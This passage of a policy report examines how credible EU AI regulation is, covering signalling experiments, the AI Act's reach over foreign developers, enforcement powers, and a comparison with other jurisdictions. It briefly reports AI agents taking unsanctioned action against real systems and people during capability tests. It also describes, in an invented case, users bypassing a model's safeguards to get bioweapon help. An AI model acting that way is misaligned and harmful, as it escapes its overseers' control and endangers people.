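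On this evidence, the EU would gain the most credibility as an enforcer from steps that would be damaging to reverse, such as setting a date for the first fines. Funding a testing institute each year would probably add less credibility, even if the total spending were large.

Quek finds a historical parallel in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Shortly before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, he learned that the Americans had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties. Such preparations are a reducible cost because they would reduce the losses if war came. But Khrushchev also learned around the same time that American forces were on higher alert and that an invasion of Cuba might be close, so nobody can tell how much the hospital order influenced his proposal.

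### Senders who signal and receivers who do not respond

A signal can be good evidence and still have no effect on the people who see it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, reported three experiments, including signalling games played for money. The games randomly assigned each sender high or low resolve. Senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had sunk costs. Even a costless threat made 51% of receivers back down in an online version and 56% in a laboratory version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

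The sunk cost in these games was 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In theory that was enough to separate the two types of sender, so a receiver who reasoned as the model assumes should have responded to it. The later survey experiments suggest one explanation, that people judge a signal by how large its cost looks and do not work out which senders could have borne it.

Officials who do the same might dismiss a European rule because its cost seems small, or give too much weight to a dramatic tariff dispute.

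A newer experiment found that receivers do recognise tied hands. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Participants read that Country A objected to an American military base in a neighbouring country. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force and in others he made no threat, but in every version Country A ended up doing nothing.

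Participants were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think the leader's own people would approve of him when he had made an empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before participants knew how the story ended, a threat also made them more likely to expect an attack if the Americans stayed, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

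This is encouraging for a regulator that wants foreigners to believe its deadlines, because it shows that ordinary Americans can see why a foreign leader would find it awkward to back down. But the experiment does not establish that they believed the threat for that reason. The comparison group read about no threat, and a threat could make an attack seem more likely for other reasons, such as the damage to a country's international reputation if it did not follow through. It is also unclear whether Americans would expect the European Commission to find backing down similarly awkward, since voters do not elect it directly and many could not name a commissioner.

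### Different receivers, different conclusions

Foreign officials would decide what to make of the AI Act, but evidence about such people is scarce. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved these politicians thought another state was, and the public responded to both as well. This similarity gives some reassurance about the other studies, which used ordinary citizens. The sunk-cost result conflicts with the 2016 games, in which sunk costs had no effect on receivers. The results may differ because judging a described signal is a different task from deciding whether to give way to one.

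The politicians differed a lot in how credible they found the same signal. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained the differences, but their military and political experience did not. An experienced negotiator may therefore be no better than a newcomer at judging the AI Act's credibility, and two negotiators in the same delegation could reach opposite conclusions.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun found a similar problem in *Price of Peace*, their study of American opinion on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. On average, people revised their beliefs in response to costly signals, but those who needed the least reassurance revised them most, so the signals polarised opinion. An average effect can hide this. If the AI Act made a foreign government's safety experts more confident in the EU but had no effect on its trade officials, who are the most likely to obstruct cooperation, a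 survey would still record a modest success.

### Reassurance in the laboratory

Reassuring people appears to be harder than threatening them. In Kim's survey experiment, the American public saw mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. Quek's ratings may therefore be too optimistic about signals of restraint. If people do not find large troop withdrawals reassuring, a government that has never had an AI programme is unlikely to reassure them by renouncing one.

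Kim's participants judged a single gesture, whereas in Kydd's model two players build trust over two rounds. Yoder and Haynes tested that model at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. In each game the computer paired two players at random and made each one benign or hostile. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and $0.67 for cheating a partner who cooperated. A hostile player earned $0.67 if both cooperated and $1 for cheating a partner who cooperated. Players of either type earned $0.33 if both refused to cooperate and nothing if their partner cheated them.

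The first round's payoffs were those of the second multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two thirds. After the first round they guessed their partner's type and earned a $0.50 bonus if they were right.

Cooperation at low stakes was poor evidence of good intentions. With the factor at 0.2, hostile players often cooperated too, and benign players, who were about half of all players, sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals. With the factor at 2, benign players sent nearly 85% of the cooperative signals, but far fewer benign players were willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of benign players were therefore most likely to cooperate in the second round when the stakes in the first were intermediate, as Kydd's model predicts.

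The low-stakes result is the closest thing to experimental evidence on rules with a low race cost. A receiver who started at 50% and saw such a signal would have been right to move up slightly, to a little under 60%. This is close to the figure in the earlier invented example of a government that gives up little by legislating. Participants' beliefs also moved less after low-cost cooperation than after costly cooperation, as they should in theory.

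The effect was smaller than the theory predicted. According to the model, pairs of benign players should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust. Their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40% across all levels of trust, and at 54% when initial trust was high. When initial trust was low, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes, although Kydd had argued that mistrustful states could always succeed by starting with a smaller step.

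Part of the explanation is that many players were more pessimistic than the evidence justified. In conditions where benign players would have done better to cooperate in the first round, 43.4% of them refused. At high trust and a factor of 0.6, cooperating was worth $0.91 on average and refusing $0.65. Players who wrongly refused also learned less when their partner cooperated. Their trust rose by 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.254 for players who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. They did not improve with practice.

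Yoder and Haynes point out that officials may be more rational than students, so the model's predictions could be more accurate outside the laboratory. But officials also have advisers, rivals and voters who urge them to assume the worst. If a pattern like the laboratory one holds between governments, a rule that gives up little in the AI race would do least to reassure the governments that distrust the regulator most.

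### The missing experiment

No published experiment or survey of officials seems to have varied which government regulates AI, or how much that government has at stake. In the studies above, the signal restrains the sender or puts the sender at risk. Country X bears the burden of its own threat, and a benign player who cooperates exposes only herself to being cheated. No study has a sender that restrains another country's companies, so none tests whether people discount a rule because foreigners bear most of the burden.

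A survey experiment could test this directly. Participants would read that a government had passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to show that the models are safe before release. Half would read that the leading developers are based in that country, and half that they are all based abroad. Independently, half would read that a powerful foreign government had threatened tariffs before the vote, so the legislators knew they were risking tariffs. One comparison group would read about a government that only made a speech about AI risk, and another about a government that did nothing.

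Participants would then answer three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 6: whether this government would hold back if it could lead the AI race, whether it really believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether it would penalise a large company that broke the law. If the theory is right, having developers at home should raise the first answer the most. The threat of tariffs should raise the third answer and perhaps the second, but hardly affect the first. The threat should also raise the second answer more when the developers are abroad, because a government that hosts them already gives up a lot by adopting the rule.

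That last prediction concerns a difference between two differences, which takes a large sample to detect. Quek's results imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. An experiment would therefore need about 500 people in each of the four main groups, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect of this kind. Quek had about 140 in each group.

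The main difficulty in the design is that people told a country has no leading AI developers may assume it is also poor, weak or technically ignorant. Takei and colleagues faced a similar problem, since readers might imagine a European country when they read "democracy" and a Middle Eastern one when they read "dictatorship". They therefore also randomly varied the countries' location, military strength and motives. An AI study could do the same with wealth, market size and technical expertise. It would also make sense to run one version with invented countries, to isolate the effect of the costs, and another with the EU, the UK and the United States, to show how much of that effect remains when participants have existing opinions. Asking for their views before and after they read about the law would show whether it polarised them.

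A laboratory game could examine the costs more precisely. Suppose a rule is worth 2 to an unconcerned sender and 7 to a concerned one, as in the earlier example, and a receiver earns money for guessing the sender's type. In one version, the rule costs the sender 4 directly. In another, it costs the sender 1 and a third player bears most of the burden, but the sender knows in advance that this player will retaliate by taking 3 from it. Only a concerned sender should adopt the rule in either version, so the receiver should be equally confident in both. If receivers were much less confident in the second version, this would show that they discount a signal when someone else bears most of the burden, even though the sender's total cost is the same. A third version, with a cost of 1 and no retaliation, would check whether receivers read too much into a rule that both types would adopt.

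Officials who work on AI policy would be the best participants, but they are few and busy. A conjoint experiment, in which each official judges several pairs of invented laws that differ in many features, would get more information from a small sample. Serving officials in Beijing would be particularly hard to recruit, and their answers might only repeat government policy. Former officials and academic advisers are probably the closest available substitute.

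## What the legal texts let a regulator do to foreign developers

Participants in these experiments could assume that Country X had an army. But an American official who hears that the EU will hold foreign developers to its safety rules first has to check whether EU law gives anyone the means to do so, since a company with no office, staff or data centre in Europe might seem out of reach.

### How the AI Act reaches a company abroad

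Article 2 of the AI Act applies the law to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is, roughly, an organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, call this the market-location principle and note that other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, also use it. The Act applies regardless of where the company trained the model or whether it charges for it.

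Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists several ways to do this, including downloads, cloud services, integration into applications and access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A Californian company that accepts requests from programmers in France has therefore placed its model on the EU market, even if the model runs only in a data centre in Oregon.

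The Act has a wider reach for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. It covers a foreign system if people use its output in the EU, even when nobody offers the system there. Hermanns and colleagues give the example of a European company that hires a foreign recruitment service. If the service uses an AI system for the work, that system has to comply. But this rule concerns systems, so it does not by itself impose a model provider's duties on the developer of the underlying model.

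Article 54 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (AGORA, 2024) also requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. According to White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024), the representative can be any organisation in the EU that has accepted a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. This gives the AI Office a contact in the EU but may not give it a useful target for fines, because the representative could be a small firm and the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to providers. The law firm Freshfields also points out that the roles of importer and distributor exist only for AI systems, so the Commission cannot pursue a European importer of the model instead.

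The heaviest duties apply to systemic-risk models. Models are presumed to pose systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission does not first have to prove what they can do. A provider that contests the presumption has to argue from the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk.

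Article 55 requires providers in this tier to test their models, report serious incidents, and assess and mitigate risks, including those that stem from a model's development. They also have to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Because this duty is a condition of market access, a company that keeps its model on servers in California has to secure them in order to sell the model in Lisbon.

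### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The least intrusive power in the European Commission's official text of the Act is in *Article 91*, which lets the Commission request the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

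Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, when it evaluates a model. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. These provisions matter for the quality of the evidence as well as for the regulator's authority, because an evaluator who can see only a model's answers might miss a capability that the developer's safeguards conceal.

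Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and then close the matter.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets a fine for a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act, inadequate answers to information requests and refusal to give access for an evaluation. The 3% limit is the higher of the two for any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so it is the one that applies to the largest developers.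 The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission can also act faster, before it opens formal proceedings. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and has a prima facie case that a provider has broken the Act, the implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. A developer might challenge this power in court, because under the Act the Commission is to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and the articles on evaluations, corrective measures and fines do not mention interim bans. The Commission could reply that an interim ban only brings forward a restriction it is already entitled to request. Until a court decides, other governments should treat the power as probable rather than certain.

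### One model from California

Suppose a Californian company has an annual turnover of €20 billion, of which €4 billion comes from the EU, where it makes a profit of €1 billion. It has no European office. In January 2027 it starts training a new model that will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, thirty times the EU threshold. (The company and its figures are invented.)

The company needs no European licence to begin training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. One duty can arise early, but only if the company intends to sell the model in Europe. Recital 112, in a copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, calls for the developer to notify the AI Office within two weeks after it becomes known that a model will meet the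 threshold. A company that has reserved the computing power for a training run of this size knows that at the start. The duty is only to give notice, so the company would not need the AI Office's permission to proceed.

By July the model is finished, and engineers in San Francisco are using it to write code and design its successor. It is unclear whether the Act covers this use. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats systemic-risk models as ineligible for this exemption. The Commission's FAQ also counts a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it internally for something essential to a product it offers. If the Californian company used the unreleased model to screen requests from its European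 customers, the AI Office could reasonably argue that the Act already applied.

A company that uses its model in San Francisco to design the model's successor is not doing anything that involves the EU market, and Article 2 requires a connection to the Union. One could read Recital 97 as covering every systemic-risk model everywhere, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties by themselves. The safer reading is that the EU cannot regulate what the company does with the model inside California before it offers the model, or a service that depends on it, to Europeans.

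This gap matters because some dangers can appear before release. Schwab and colleagues relate that in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A law that applies only once an AI system is placed on the market may come too late for such an accident.

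In September the company releases the model in the United States only. The Act does not require anyone to sell in Europe, so its duties still do not apply. In November the company appoints a representative in Dublin and opens the model to European customers. By then it must have assessed and reduced the systemic risks, tested the model and secured its weights.

Three months later, the scientific panel warns the AI Office that users can bypass the model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. The AI Office requests the company's test results, finds them unconvincing, consults the board of member states and begins an evaluation. Outside experts with access to the weights confirm the problem. The company could end the case here by promising better safeguards, which the Commission would make binding. Otherwise, the Commission can request that the company withdraw the model from the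 EU.

If the company refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission can then fine it up to €600 million, or 15% of its European turnover. The company can go to court, and the case might take years.

A fine is a good incentive only for a company that wants to stay in the EU or has assets the EU can seize. American courts have generally declined to collect penalties for foreign governments, so a company with no assets in Europe could probably leave without paying. A company interested only in money will comply if complying costs less than the value of its European business plus any fines the EU could still collect after it left. Otherwise it will leave. Here those fines are roughly zero, and the European business is worth €1 billion over the next year. The company would therefore spend €200 million on better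 safeguards, but it would leave rather than delay its next model worldwide at a cost of €5 billion.

The EU can therefore compel a foreign developer to do safety work that costs less than the European market is worth, but probably not to drop out of a race it hopes to win. The American government does not face this limit because it could stop the training run directly. The EU's large market is a poor substitute for hosting the developer when a rule would pause or slow development.

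Even a successful withdrawal would leave the weights in California. The company's engineers and its customers in Texas could keep using the model. If the company had published the weights, recalling them would be nearly impossible. The restriction would make the model harder to misuse from within Europe, but someone elsewhere could still use it to help design a pathogen that spreads to Europe.

### What the Code of Practice adds

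The Code of Practice goes further than the market trigger because its signatories commit to assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to deciding from those assessments whether to proceed. Schwab and colleagues describe its treatment of loss of control as an obligation not to proceed. If the Californian company had signed the Code and discovered an unacceptable risk halfway through training, it would have promised not to continue despite that risk.

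That promise is hard to enforce for a model with no connection to Europe. Breaking the Code is not grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act, although it takes commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. Signing also does not guarantee that a provider is safe from enforcement. Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but a formal presumption of conformity comes only from harmonised standards, and Schwab and colleagues found that none yet existed for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, also removed the Commission's power to make the Code general law.

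The Code might still change how developers train the models they offer worldwide. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing views. Christoph (2026) argues that compliance with AI rules is divisible, since a developer can offer the same model everywhere and give Europeans more paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) holds that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would be expensive. Each argument seems right for different duties. A company can write a risk report for EU regulators and withhold it from everyone else, but it cannot protect model weights from theft only for its European customers. It would also have little reason to remove a safeguard from the American version if keeping it had no drawbacks. If the safeguard made the model less useful, two versions might be worth the trouble.

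The number of developers that have signed and their responses to the AI Office's requests are evidence of how developers behave, not of what the law says. The legal text alone suggests that a regulator in a jurisdiction without frontier developers has more influence over how developers make models safe than over whether they build them.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues read the official texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills from their twenty jurisdictions to find out how unusual these powers are. They found 101 instruments that deal with general-purpose AI or with risks specific to it. They extracted the provisions in each of their four areas, normally one per section of a document, and recorded who has to do what, at what stage and with what consequence. They coded the legal force of the document separately from the force of its wording, since a guideline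 can use "must" without binding anyone. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence.

A language model helped with much of the extraction, but a researcher checked each entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The result was 382 provisions and 205 absences.

Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Even this count overstates how much law applies to foreign developers, because many of the binding provisions cover other parties. Brazil's, for instance, concern matters such as its courts' own use of AI and synthetic material in election campaigns. But the count can also understate how much a government demands, since a single section can contain a very demanding duty. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat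 favours the EU, because they built their categories partly from the AI Act.

Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six are binding, and two of those, Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, apply to the organisation that built the model. The study's abstract contradicts this count by stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The abstract may be closer to the truth. Article 30 of the Korean act mainly concerns support for verification and certification, and businesses must only make an effort to obtain them for high-impact AI, which is a weaker duty than having to test a model. Schwab and colleagues also found no provider outside the EU with a binding duty, already in force, to report serious AI incidents.

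The study groups the UK with Japan and Canada, where the state builds the capacity to evaluate models and developers take part by agreement. In the sample, only the UK AI Security Institute's description of its approach and the EU's Code of Practice include human uplift testing, which measures how much a model would help a malicious user. This makes the UK among the most ambitious jurisdictions in what it examines. But if the institute concluded that the Californian model was dangerous, it could publish its findings or warn ministers, and the company could still release the model.

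The UK might still learn about the danger first. The company could give the institute access in July, while its engineers were testing the model and before the AI Act clearly applied. The EU would have a right to demand access only after the model, or a service that depended on it, reached the EU market. A British warning could therefore come in time to prevent a release, whereas the AI Office could probably only end one that had already begun. But a developer with something to hide could refuse access, and no British law would require it to explain why.

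The text of South Korea's law resembles the EU's, and these are the only two jurisdictions in the study whose duties depend on a property of the model itself. Under South Korea's implementing decree, a model is covered only if it meets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, is state of the art, and has a severe enough potential impact. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the Korean class. The Californian model would meet the Korean compute threshold and might well meet the other two conditions.

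South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Article 36 requires an AI business without a Korean address to appoint a domestic agent if its sales or number of users exceed levels set by decree. The version promulgated in January 2025 caps administrative fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That is too little to matter to a large Californian developer, so its compliance depends much more on wanting to stay on good terms with the Korean government and its own customers.

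| | European Union | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on developers of general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute that brings added duties | 10²⁵ operations (rebuttable) | 10²⁶ operations, plus two other tests | None |
| Local representative for foreign developers | Required | Required above a certain size | Not required |
| Evaluation body able to act on its findings | Yes | No | No |
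| Highest fine under the AI law | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won | No such law |

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have small AI industries, but all four have drafted bills that would go at least as far as South Korea, giving providers binding duties on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues ask whether countries with larger AI industries are less ambitious, as one would expect if the fear of falling behind in the AI race deters governments from regulating. Four bills are too few to answer the question. None has become law, and two Chilean experts consulted for the study did not expect Chile's to advance in its present form. Strict bills may be easier to draft in countries with little to lose in the race, but they are evidently not easy to pass there.

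### What a power says about its use

Looking only at binding duties can understate what governments can make companies do. Japan has no binding law in any of the four areas, yet an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The Japanese government also sets testing requirements for the AI it buys, which a foreign developer would have to meet to sell to it.

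Knowing that a regulator lacks a power is much stronger evidence about formal enforcement than knowing that it has one. The UK cannot fine a developer for refusing an evaluation until Parliament passes a law, however worried its ministers are. The EU can, but having the power doesn't make a fine likely. The AI Act uses "shall" for providers' obligations but "may" for the Commission's powers to request information, conduct evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines. If the scientific panel raised an alarm about the Californian model, those articles would not oblige the Commission to demand the weights or ask for the model's withdrawal.

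A government that did not intend to confront a foreign company could have written the same articles, because a legal power has few consequences until a regulator uses it. Using it would deprive European customers of the model and might anger Washington. The text shows that the EU could use the power, but foreign observers have to look at what the AI Office and the developers do to judge whether it would.

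## How foreign developers have responded to EU rules

If foreign developers could ignore the AI Act, the EU would have risked little by passing it, because developers would have no reason to leave Europe and Washington would have less reason to retaliate. The value of the Act's extraterritorial reach as a signal to other governments therefore depends on whether foreign companies change their behavior because of it. By the end of 2026, there was a fair amount of evidence about what these companies had signed and reported, but much less about whether they had changed how they build models.

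### The conditions for a Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". It is de jure when other governments copy the rules, and de facto when companies apply them elsewhere without being legally required to. The General Data Protection Regulation is the usual example of both. It inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, and companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

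Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the AI Act would spread in the same way. The Act was then a proposal with no specific duties for general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. They still thought a de facto effect might occur for such models, because developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. In their analysis, five conditions make such an effect more likely: a large market that multinational companies serve, rules stricter than those elsewhere, a capable regulator, demand that holds up when a product becomes more expensive or less useful, and a high cost of making a separate version for Europe.

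Frontier models easily meet the first condition. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) puts the EU market at 450 million consumers, and the leading American developers all sell there.

The EU's rules are still stricter than anyone else's, but the gap has narrowed. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. A large American developer now has to do both even if it has no European customers. The AI Act can change its behaviour only where the Act goes further than California's law, for instance by giving the AI Office a right to evaluate the model.

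The regulator's capacity is more doubtful. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the staffing nowhere near enough, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Even with more staff and a legal right to examine a model, the AI Office can still depend on the government that hosts the developer. The same article reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

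Demand is harder to assess, partly because writers use "inelastic" in two senses. Crum, following Bradford, means that producers cannot easily divert their business away from the regulating market. Siegmann and Anderljung mean that customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product worse. Developers sometimes withhold products from Europe, but European customers have few ways to escape the rules. A hospital in Lyon cannot relocate, and every supplier it might switch to, including Mistral, is subject to the same Act. Customers elsewhere have more choice. A Brazilian company that disliked a safeguard designed for Europeans could buy a rival's model. The more competitive the world market is, the more a developer loses by applying a burdensome European standard everywhere.

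Crum doubts for other reasons that the AI Act will become the global standard. The risks of AI are more uncertain than those of earlier digital technologies, and the Act mostly prescribes procedures, leaving much of their content open. A duty to assess and mitigate risks is easy to follow worldwide, because a company that already assesses its models can often comply by writing down what it does. The rule would then seem to have a de facto effect abroad, although companies' practices had hardly changed.

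### Which measures a developer can confine to Europe

The dispute over divisibility concerns the remaining condition, the cost of a separate European version. Schwab and colleagues summarize Christoph as expecting only the paperwork to differ between markets, but Christoph's argument in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* is narrower. Christoph imagines a frontier developer's compliance team preparing the first safety report under the Code of Practice. The team can write it for the AI Office alone or in a form that other regulators can also use.

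Christoph wants the EU to make the second option easier with a common template for reporting the model version tested, the evaluators' access and methods, and the dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the results without repeating the tests. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, the team may end up preparing five different packages.

This concerns documents, which are easy to confine to one jurisdiction, so it is compatible with Iradukunda's point that separate versions of a model are expensive. The disagreement is about how many of the EU's requirements apply to documents and how many to the model.

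Siegmann and Anderljung's idea of "early forking" helps to classify foreign developers' responses to EU rules. A company forks early when it changes a basic feature of a product near the start of development and then maintains two versions. This is expensive for a frontier model because training it is most of the work. A developer can fork late more cheaply by putting a filter between the finished model and its European users, without changing the model.

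Take again the invented Californian company that earns €1 billion a year in Europe. For each measure it can comply everywhere or make a separate arrangement for Europe, and it will choose whichever costs less, or leave if both cost more than the European business is worth. (These figures are also invented, in millions of euros.)

| Measure | Cost if applied everywhere | Cost of a separate European arrangement | The company's choice |
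|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft | 200 | 900, for a second model | Everywhere |
| Blocking some biology questions that researchers also ask | 40, mostly lost sales | 5 | Europe only |
| Writing a detailed risk report for regulators | 3 | 2 | Europe only |
| Postponing the next model by several months | 5,000 | 1,500 | Leave Europe |

The EU changes what happens outside Europe only in the first row, where the measure is hard to separate and also costs less than the European market is worth. The filter shows that a safeguard can be technical and still divisible. Some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws in this way, redesigning only the services they offered to Europeans, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

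Companies do not always separate markets when they could. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security for its weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did so for customers everywhere under its own safety policy, two months before the Commission published the Code. A worldwide safeguard that matches a European rule therefore does not by itself show a Brussels effect.

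The Brussels Times opinion article is more hopeful about the effect and cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of the companies that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, with more in the United States than in any other country. This shows that foreign companies know about the law, but the proportion is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the sample is European. If four fifths of the sample were based outside the EU, a European company would still be roughly four times as likely as a foreign one to mention the Act. Mentioning a law is also much easier than changing a product to comply with it, and most of the companies presumably use AI but do not train frontier models.

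### Who signed the Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares. Meta has not. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. (Soares names X, the social network in the same group, instead of xAI.) The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

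Companies that refuse to sign the Code are still bound by the AI Act and have to show compliance in some other way. A signature therefore reveals less than it would if the Code were the only source of these duties. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggests that many companies signed despite their objections because they did not want to risk non-compliance or reputational damage.

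Foreign developers' public statements about the Code were a poor guide to whether they would sign it. Google's Kent Walker warned that it risked slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe, and Meta's Joel Kaplan said that its overreach would throttle both. Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. A company loses almost nothing by complaining, and one that intends to comply has as much reason to ask for lighter rules as one that doesn't.

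Signing the Code is primarily evidence about the company, which may care about safety, face low compliance costs or want good relations with the regulator. Companies with very different attitudes to catastrophic risk might sign for either of the last two reasons. Meta's refusal seems more informative because it was unusual, but it does not necessarily mean that Meta cares less about safety. Its main models in 2025 were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them. A developer cannot easily monitor or withdraw such models, so Meta would have found the Code's commitments harder to keep. xAI's partial signature is easier to interpret because it covered only the safety chapter, which showed that xAI did not object to safety duties as such.

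Foreign governments could also treat the signatures as indirect evidence about whether the EU will enforce the Act. Large developers have money at stake and employ people to predict what the Commission will do. If these developers thought it would never enforce the Act, they would gain less from joining a scheme that makes compliance easier to demonstrate.

The inference is weak, however, because a company can have reason to sign without expecting enforcement. Suppose following the Code would cost the Californian company €20 million more than doing the least it thought it could get away with. Signing would lower its expected costs if it cut the risk of the maximum €600 million fine by more than about 3.3 percentage points. A company that thought the EU would probably never fine anyone could still find this worthwhile. Signing may also bring some influence, since the AI Office chairs a taskforce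 of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently.

The absence of Chinese developers is even weaker evidence of the EU's resolve, because they may have few European customers to lose, or may publish their weights and expect Europeans to use the models anyway. Some have still had to deal with the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October 2026 that several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The newspaper does not name the companies or say whether the questions concerned safety or copyright.

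### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is well placed to know because his firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

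In one set of requests, the Commission asked more than thirty companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the AI Office's informal questions. In the other set, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

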